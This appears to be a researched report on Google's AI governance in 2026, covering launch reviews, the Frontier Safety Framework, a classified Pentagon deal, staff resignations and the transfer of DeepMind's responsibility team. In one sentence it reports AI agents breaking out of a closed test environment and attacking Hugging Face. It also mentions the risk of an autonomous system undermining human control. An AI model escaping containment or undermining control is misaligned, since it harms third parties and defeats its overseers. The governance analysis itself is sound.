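A year earlier, Google had given examples of its requirements for applications. Those that generate audiovisual content must include a reliable way to identify it as AI-generated, such as the SynthID watermark, and those open to minors may need parental supervision.

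Requirements like these are in some ways more useful to a reviewer than the AI Principles were, because a reviewer can check whether a video generator watermarks its output without weighing benefits against risks. Google also wrote in 2026 that it reviews application launches "systematically". If it does, it has closed the largest gap in the old system, which let most consumer product teams skip an ethics review.

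The process is much weaker at deciding whether Google should build a product at all. In 2022, Google listed non-approval as a possible result of a review. In the 2026 description of launch review, the experts find either that the safeguards are adequate or that the product needs more. Reviewers may still refuse launches, but Google no longer presents refusal as a normal outcome.

### Who approves a launch

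Google named three kinds of forum in the 2026 report.

| Forum | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves model releases |
| Application-focused launch review forums | Not stated | Review products built with the models |
| AGI Futures Council | Members of Google's senior management and of the board of Alphabet, its parent company | Advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence |

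Applications also go through "centralized expert risk reviews", but Google didn't identify the experts or the division they work in.

The Launch Review forum formally has more authority than Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which could only recommend whether to release a model. The forum approves releases, so it can presumably refuse them. Google did not mention the RSC in the 2026 report, so it's unclear whether the forum replaced the council, receives its advice or has the same members. Google also left out the Advanced Technology Review Council, which used to decide the hardest cases for the whole company.

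In its 2025 report, Google said more than it had before about who made launch decisions, describing them as executives with "expertise in responsible AI". That would be better than a council of product, research and business executives if the expertise is real and the reviewers don't also run the products. Google did not say whether Pichai or another executive could overrule them.

The AGI Futures Council gives Alphabet's directors a formal place in discussions about AI. However, it only gives advice, and its topics are broad, such as international standards and "scientific moonshots", so an employee who objected to an upcoming launch would have little reason to go to it.

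### The missing review count

Google last published a yearly total of AI Principles reviews for 2023, reporting more than 500. The 2026 report gives no total and has no case studies like the older ones in which Google explained why it had held back a product. Its case studies cover subjects such as flood forecasting, eye disease and the safety of Gemini 3.

Google still publishes other figures. In the summary of its 2025 report, it counted more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety, and 19,000 security professionals who had used its risk self-assessment. The 350 red-team exercises are more relevant because they concern Google's own systems, but that figure measures only how much testing Google did. It doesn't show what Google decided afterwards, such as whether to delay a launch.

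The old review totals were also poor evidence. The number of launches that reviewers delayed for more than, say, a month would have been more useful.

### The capability threshold

Google DeepMind also checks its strongest models under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By the time of the 2026 report, Google had added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically and substantially manipulate the people it talks to.

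A model's measured abilities trigger the safeguards, so testers can warn of a danger before anyone debates the product's benefits. Google's February 2025 update set out a procedure for preventing people from misusing critical capabilities in its deployed systems. It also recommended stronger security where the theft of a model would be most dangerous, and addressed the risk that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control.

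Google published its reasons for judging Gemini 3 safe to deploy. In the 2026 report it also named three independent evaluators, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and said that the UK AI Security Institute had early access.

It's less clear who decides that the safeguards are sufficient. Google wrote in the 2026 report that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", without attributing that judgment to a particular council. The Launch Review forum presumably sees the results, since it approves model releases.

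A capability threshold also can't settle every question about a release, because it is based on what a model can do, not who is buying it. A model may stay below every threshold and still help an army choose targets. If that use is legal, Google's staff may not regard it as misuse.

### The Pentagon agreement

The military was already a large Google customer. The Pentagon launched a Gemini-powered platform for its staff in December 2025, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the unclassified work of the Pentagon's three million personnel. On 27 April Google amended an existing contract to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with similar agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

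Journalists have reported these main terms:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons if "appropriate" human control and oversight are missing.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

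Turner and The Next Web regard the second term as advice that does not bind the Pentagon. The wording supports this view, because "should not" is weaker than "may not" and the quoted passage does not define "appropriate". The passage also covers only domestic surveillance, and its condition about human oversight could be read as permitting even that if a person supervises it.

Google could have asked for stricter terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described its contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. But Google was under unusual pressure. In January the Pentagon had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the government labelled it a supply-chain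 risk. A Google reviewer who insisted on binding limits would have been asking the company to risk the same treatment.

The agreement also weakens several stages of Google's launch process. Developers add filters to reduce risk, but the government can ask Google to change them. Google normally monitors its products for misuse after launch, but it can't see what the military asks Gemini on a network that is cut off from the internet. Turner asked how Google could weigh benefits against harms without knowing what the "lawful purposes" would be. Google never knows in advance everything a customer will do with a general-purpose tool, but with most customers it can find out later and cut off access.

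### Protest and resignations

More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that only refusing could guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harms. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google signed the contract within about a day and that Kent Walker defended it on 28 April.

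Turner had tried to create a new review body before the deal. His 25-page proposal would have barred the use of Google's AI in systems that attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. Seven senior employees, two of them from Google Cloud, would have reviewed defence contracts and could have delayed each one by up to ten days. They could not have blocked a contract, but if executives overrode their advice, the company's AI employees would have learned of it in a yearly report.

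In March 2026 Turner suggested that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, lead this body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Some of their subordinates liked it but warned that an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave one, and Google signed the contract a few weeks later. Turner's account is one-sided, and he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication. Still, it suggests that Google DeepMind had no quick way to consider a serious internal objection to a deal, even when the objection had its chief executive's attention.

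Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June. That month Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director was leaving over the military contracts. Dean left by early August, though no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon deal.

Two more Google DeepMind employees resigned in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, told Biddle that she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified work, and that the company seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI (Wang, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

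Fortune (2026) reported that members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. The company replied that its UK employees as a whole had not voted to unionise.

### Did anyone review the deal?

There is no public evidence that anyone reviewed the classified agreement under the AI Principles. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with the Principles. The statement was about such contracts in general, and Google did not say who had reviewed this one or what they concluded.

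Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, had made a similar claim at a staff meeting in January. He said the laboratory was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot. Claw Times, describing a recording of the meeting, quoted him as saying a "robust process" checked defence partnerships against the AI Principles, and that the main test was whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

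The deal may not have fit any of the forums in the 2026 report. Google was giving a new customer environment access to its models, which need not involve releasing a new model or application. Google says on its page *Our AI Principles* that its governance process covers model development, application deployment and monitoring after launch, but the page doesn't mention customer contracts. Google Cloud's committee for custom AI deals, if it still exists, could have reviewed the agreement, though a contract for standard access might not have been within its remit.

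Evidence of a review is stronger for another military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February 2026 the company told the government that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

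Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The ethics review may therefore not have been the only reason. But if it was decisive, reviewers could still stop a weapons project a year after Google had deleted the weapons clause. Turner, who had little reason to flatter the company, took the episode as a sign that its ethics review had real power over at least some projects.

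The two decisions fit the distinction in Google's 2025 announcement. The drone software would have been custom work for a military purpose, whereas Gemini is a general-purpose model that the Pentagon can use through a standard connection. The distinction helps Google decide what its own engineers build, but it does less to limit what the Pentagon does with Gemini. Google never announced the classified deal to its employees, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

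## The 2026 move of DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs

In early September 2026, Google moved Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, the organisation that handles the company's legal matters, public policy and lobbying. The team tested models for severe dangers and studied how chatbots affect their users. Demis Hassabis had stopped running DeepMind a month earlier, and Google was again trying to catch up with its competitors.

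### A late model and a new head of DeepMind

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. By early August the model had missed three deadlines, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Engineers at DeepMind blamed Google for neglecting the models' coding skills, and one described working 60-hour weeks to catch up. In one week in June, Google lost John Jumper, who helped invent AlphaFold, to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. Shazeer had also left in 2021, when Google wouldn't release LaMDA.

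On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer products.

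Presumably Hassabis used to decide whether to accept advice from the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), and Kavukcuoglu now does. Hassabis kept only an advisory role in the laboratory's models and research. He had not reliably supported internal critics, since Alex Turner's proposal for reviewing defence contracts made no progress after it reached him. But as a founder with a Nobel Prize, he could probably have told Pichai that a model needed another month of testing.

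Kavukcuoglu knows the review process too, having co-written DeepMind's account of how its internal committee reviewed AlphaFold. But when he took over, Pichai's message was that "we have to accelerate all this work". A source told Reuters that senior Google Cloud executives welcomed his appointment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). He had worked more closely with them than Hassabis had.

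Jeff Dean, who had sat on Google's executive review council, the ATRC, announced the same day that he was leaving to co-found a company. Google told Axios that the two changes were unrelated. Dean said that working outside a public company left room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role amid a major*, 2026). He was talking about his new research company rather than safety reviews, but the ATRC was supposed to be able to make such decisions inside Google.

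Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disagreed, saying the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But Reuters' *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* reports that staff learned at a company meeting on 6 August that some teams would move from the laboratory into corporate Google.

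### What the team did and why its members objected

The Wall Street Journal reported in late August that the AI responsibility team was one of the teams moving. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). Later reports largely repeat the Journal's article, so they add little evidence. Google's reply is better confirmation because the company defended the transfer rather than denying it.

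The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such tests check whether a model could substantially help someone make a weapon. The team also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Even rare psychological harm could affect many people, because the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August. At a hypothetical rate of one user in 10,000, about 95,000 people would be seriously harmed.

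Members of the team worried that the move would compromise the independence of their research, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to study. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions a related worry that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

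Google may have refused the requests because it feared that if it granted a few, the most employable people would all leave and the team would fall apart. The employees may have had ordinary career motives, since a famous laboratory is probably a better place for a researcher than a policy department. Still, the testers knew best how much they depended on the developers, and some were worried enough to ask for a different job.

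Google replied that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform safety for its models and products. The staff were complaining about distance from the developers, not from other responsibility teams, though Google's claim could be true if several teams had been doing similar work separately. The word "inform" describes advice, so the statement gave the team no power to hold back a model.

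Safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security apparently stayed in DeepMind, according to *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary that lists no references. The summary also reports that the transferred team kept its access to DeepMind's computing resources. If so, the team can still run large tests, provided it gets the right version of a model early enough.

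### Early access or a separate chain of command

A safety team inside a laboratory can hear about a change while the developers are still discussing it. For example, developers might plan to let a chatbot remember years of conversations, and studying whether users become too dependent on it might take eight weeks. Researchers who heard of the plan twelve weeks before the launch would finish with four weeks to spare, while those who heard four weeks before would finish a month after the public got the feature.

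Some dangers also appear before anyone proposes a launch, and a safety team that first sees a model at its launch review is too late to prevent them. In the week of the Journal's article, OpenAI published a report on how its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blueprint for Free Speech described the incident alongside the transfer.

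The disadvantage of working inside the laboratory is that the team answers to the people who want to release the model. After 5 August it ultimately answered to Kavukcuoglu, whose most important model was months late. A tester who wanted another month would have been asking the executive with the most to lose from a delay. The case for moving the team out was therefore stronger in September 2026 than it would have been a year earlier, when Google's models were more competitive. With the team in global affairs, Kavukcuoglu presumably doesn't control its budget, promotions or choice of research.

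But global affairs also includes lobbyists who try to influence the laws that apply to chatbots and lawyers who defend Google in court. If the team found that Gemini made some lonely users lonelier, legislators could cite the study and people suing Google could demand it as evidence. A manager in global affairs could avoid such findings without suppressing any, by steering researchers towards less awkward questions.

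The same interests give global affairs some reasons to support the team. Lawyers would rather learn about a danger before it leads to a lawsuit, and policy staff need to show governments that Google keeps its safety promises. Global affairs therefore has stronger reasons to make sure that testing happens than to welcome bad results, especially written ones.

The team's weapons testing and its psychological studies face different risks. Hardly anyone at Google would gain from releasing a model that helps make a biological weapon, so lobbyists are unlikely to resist a clear warning about such a model. The greater danger for weapons testing is that the team gets the model too late or doesn't know what has changed in it. Psychological studies can continue after a launch, but they are more exposed to pressure because the harms are gradual and disputed, and may come from the features that keep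 people using the product.

Google has tried a similar arrangement before. The old Responsible Innovation team was part of the compliance office, within global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. That kept it separate from the people building Bard, but the reviewers who wanted to block the chatbot still came under pressure from their own superiors.

Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, and the head of global affairs presumably does too, so Pichai can settle a disagreement between them about a release. In August he told the laboratory to "move fast and with clear purpose".

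Safety and policy staff had also shared a boss before the transfer. *Tom Lue*, a Stanford profile of DeepMind's vice president for global affairs, describes him as overseeing legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. It's unclear whether the AI responsibility team was one of them. If it was, the conflict between lobbying and safety already existed before the transfer, but the team lost its place inside the laboratory, which had partly reduced that conflict.

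Google could have eased the trade-off by giving the team written guarantees, such as access to every major version of a model, without safety filters, at fixed stages of development, and a direct route to Alphabet's board. None of the reports on the transfer describes such guarantees.

### The opposite move in 2024

Two and a half years earlier, Google had moved a different group of safety researchers into the laboratory.

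| | April 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | The Responsible AI team | The AI responsibility team |
| From | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| To | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
| Google's reason | To be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" | To bring its responsibility teams "closer together" |

Pichai's stated reason in 2024 was that researchers would do better work near the developers. The AI responsibility team raised almost the same point as an objection in 2026, when it feared that its work would suffer away from the developers. Google's 2026 statement did not explain what had changed.

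Google can partly defend both moves. In 2024 it also sent other responsibility staff to Trust and Safety, so it never claimed that all such staff should work alongside the developers. Work on the model itself could belong in the laboratory, and work on finished products in a central organisation. By that logic, Google had a fair case for moving the people who study chatbot users, but a much weaker one for moving those who test models for weapons risks, because they need to know what the developers have just changed.

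The best argument for the 2026 move may be that it puts the transferred staff in the same organisation as Trust and Safety. That division was reportedly part of global affairs in 2024, and most of the old Responsible Innovation team had joined it. If it is still there, the transferred staff could design more realistic tests by learning from colleagues who see how users misuse Google's products. The move would also reunite some of the specialists whom Google scattered in 2024, though without restoring a central team that everyone knew how to find.

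### The RSC after the move

It's unclear whether the RSC still meets or who chairs it. Early in the year, Google DeepMind listed Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as its chairs. King's title, vice president for responsibility, suggests she may have overseen the transferred team, though the reports don't name its head. If she moved with the team, the council either has a chair from outside DeepMind or needs to replace her.

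A more important uncertainty is where the council gets its evidence. Before the move, at least some of it came from staff inside the laboratory. Google DeepMind's job advert *Emerging Impacts Manager* describes someone who would work with technical teams, assess the safety and real-world effects of models, and share the analysis with the council. The advert doesn't show whether this job belonged to the AI responsibility team.

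If the transferred staff still prepare the assessments, the council may get more independent evidence than before, because they no longer work for the leaders who read it. That would be an improvement, as long as they have enough access to the models. If staff who stayed behind now prepare them, they have better access but answer to the executive in charge of shipping Gemini. The Launch Review forum may also have replaced the council.

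Testing for severe risks continued after the team moved. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners within about four weeks of the transfer, and the model's long safety report followed in October. But some of that testing probably took place before the transfer, so the report is weak evidence about the new arrangement. A model developed entirely after September 2026 would provide better evidence.

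If the team's access does shrink, outsiders may not find out. They learned about the overruled Bard evaluation because employees spoke to journalists. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say in public. If similar terms cover the people who moved to global affairs, a tester who gets a model too late may be able to complain only to colleagues.
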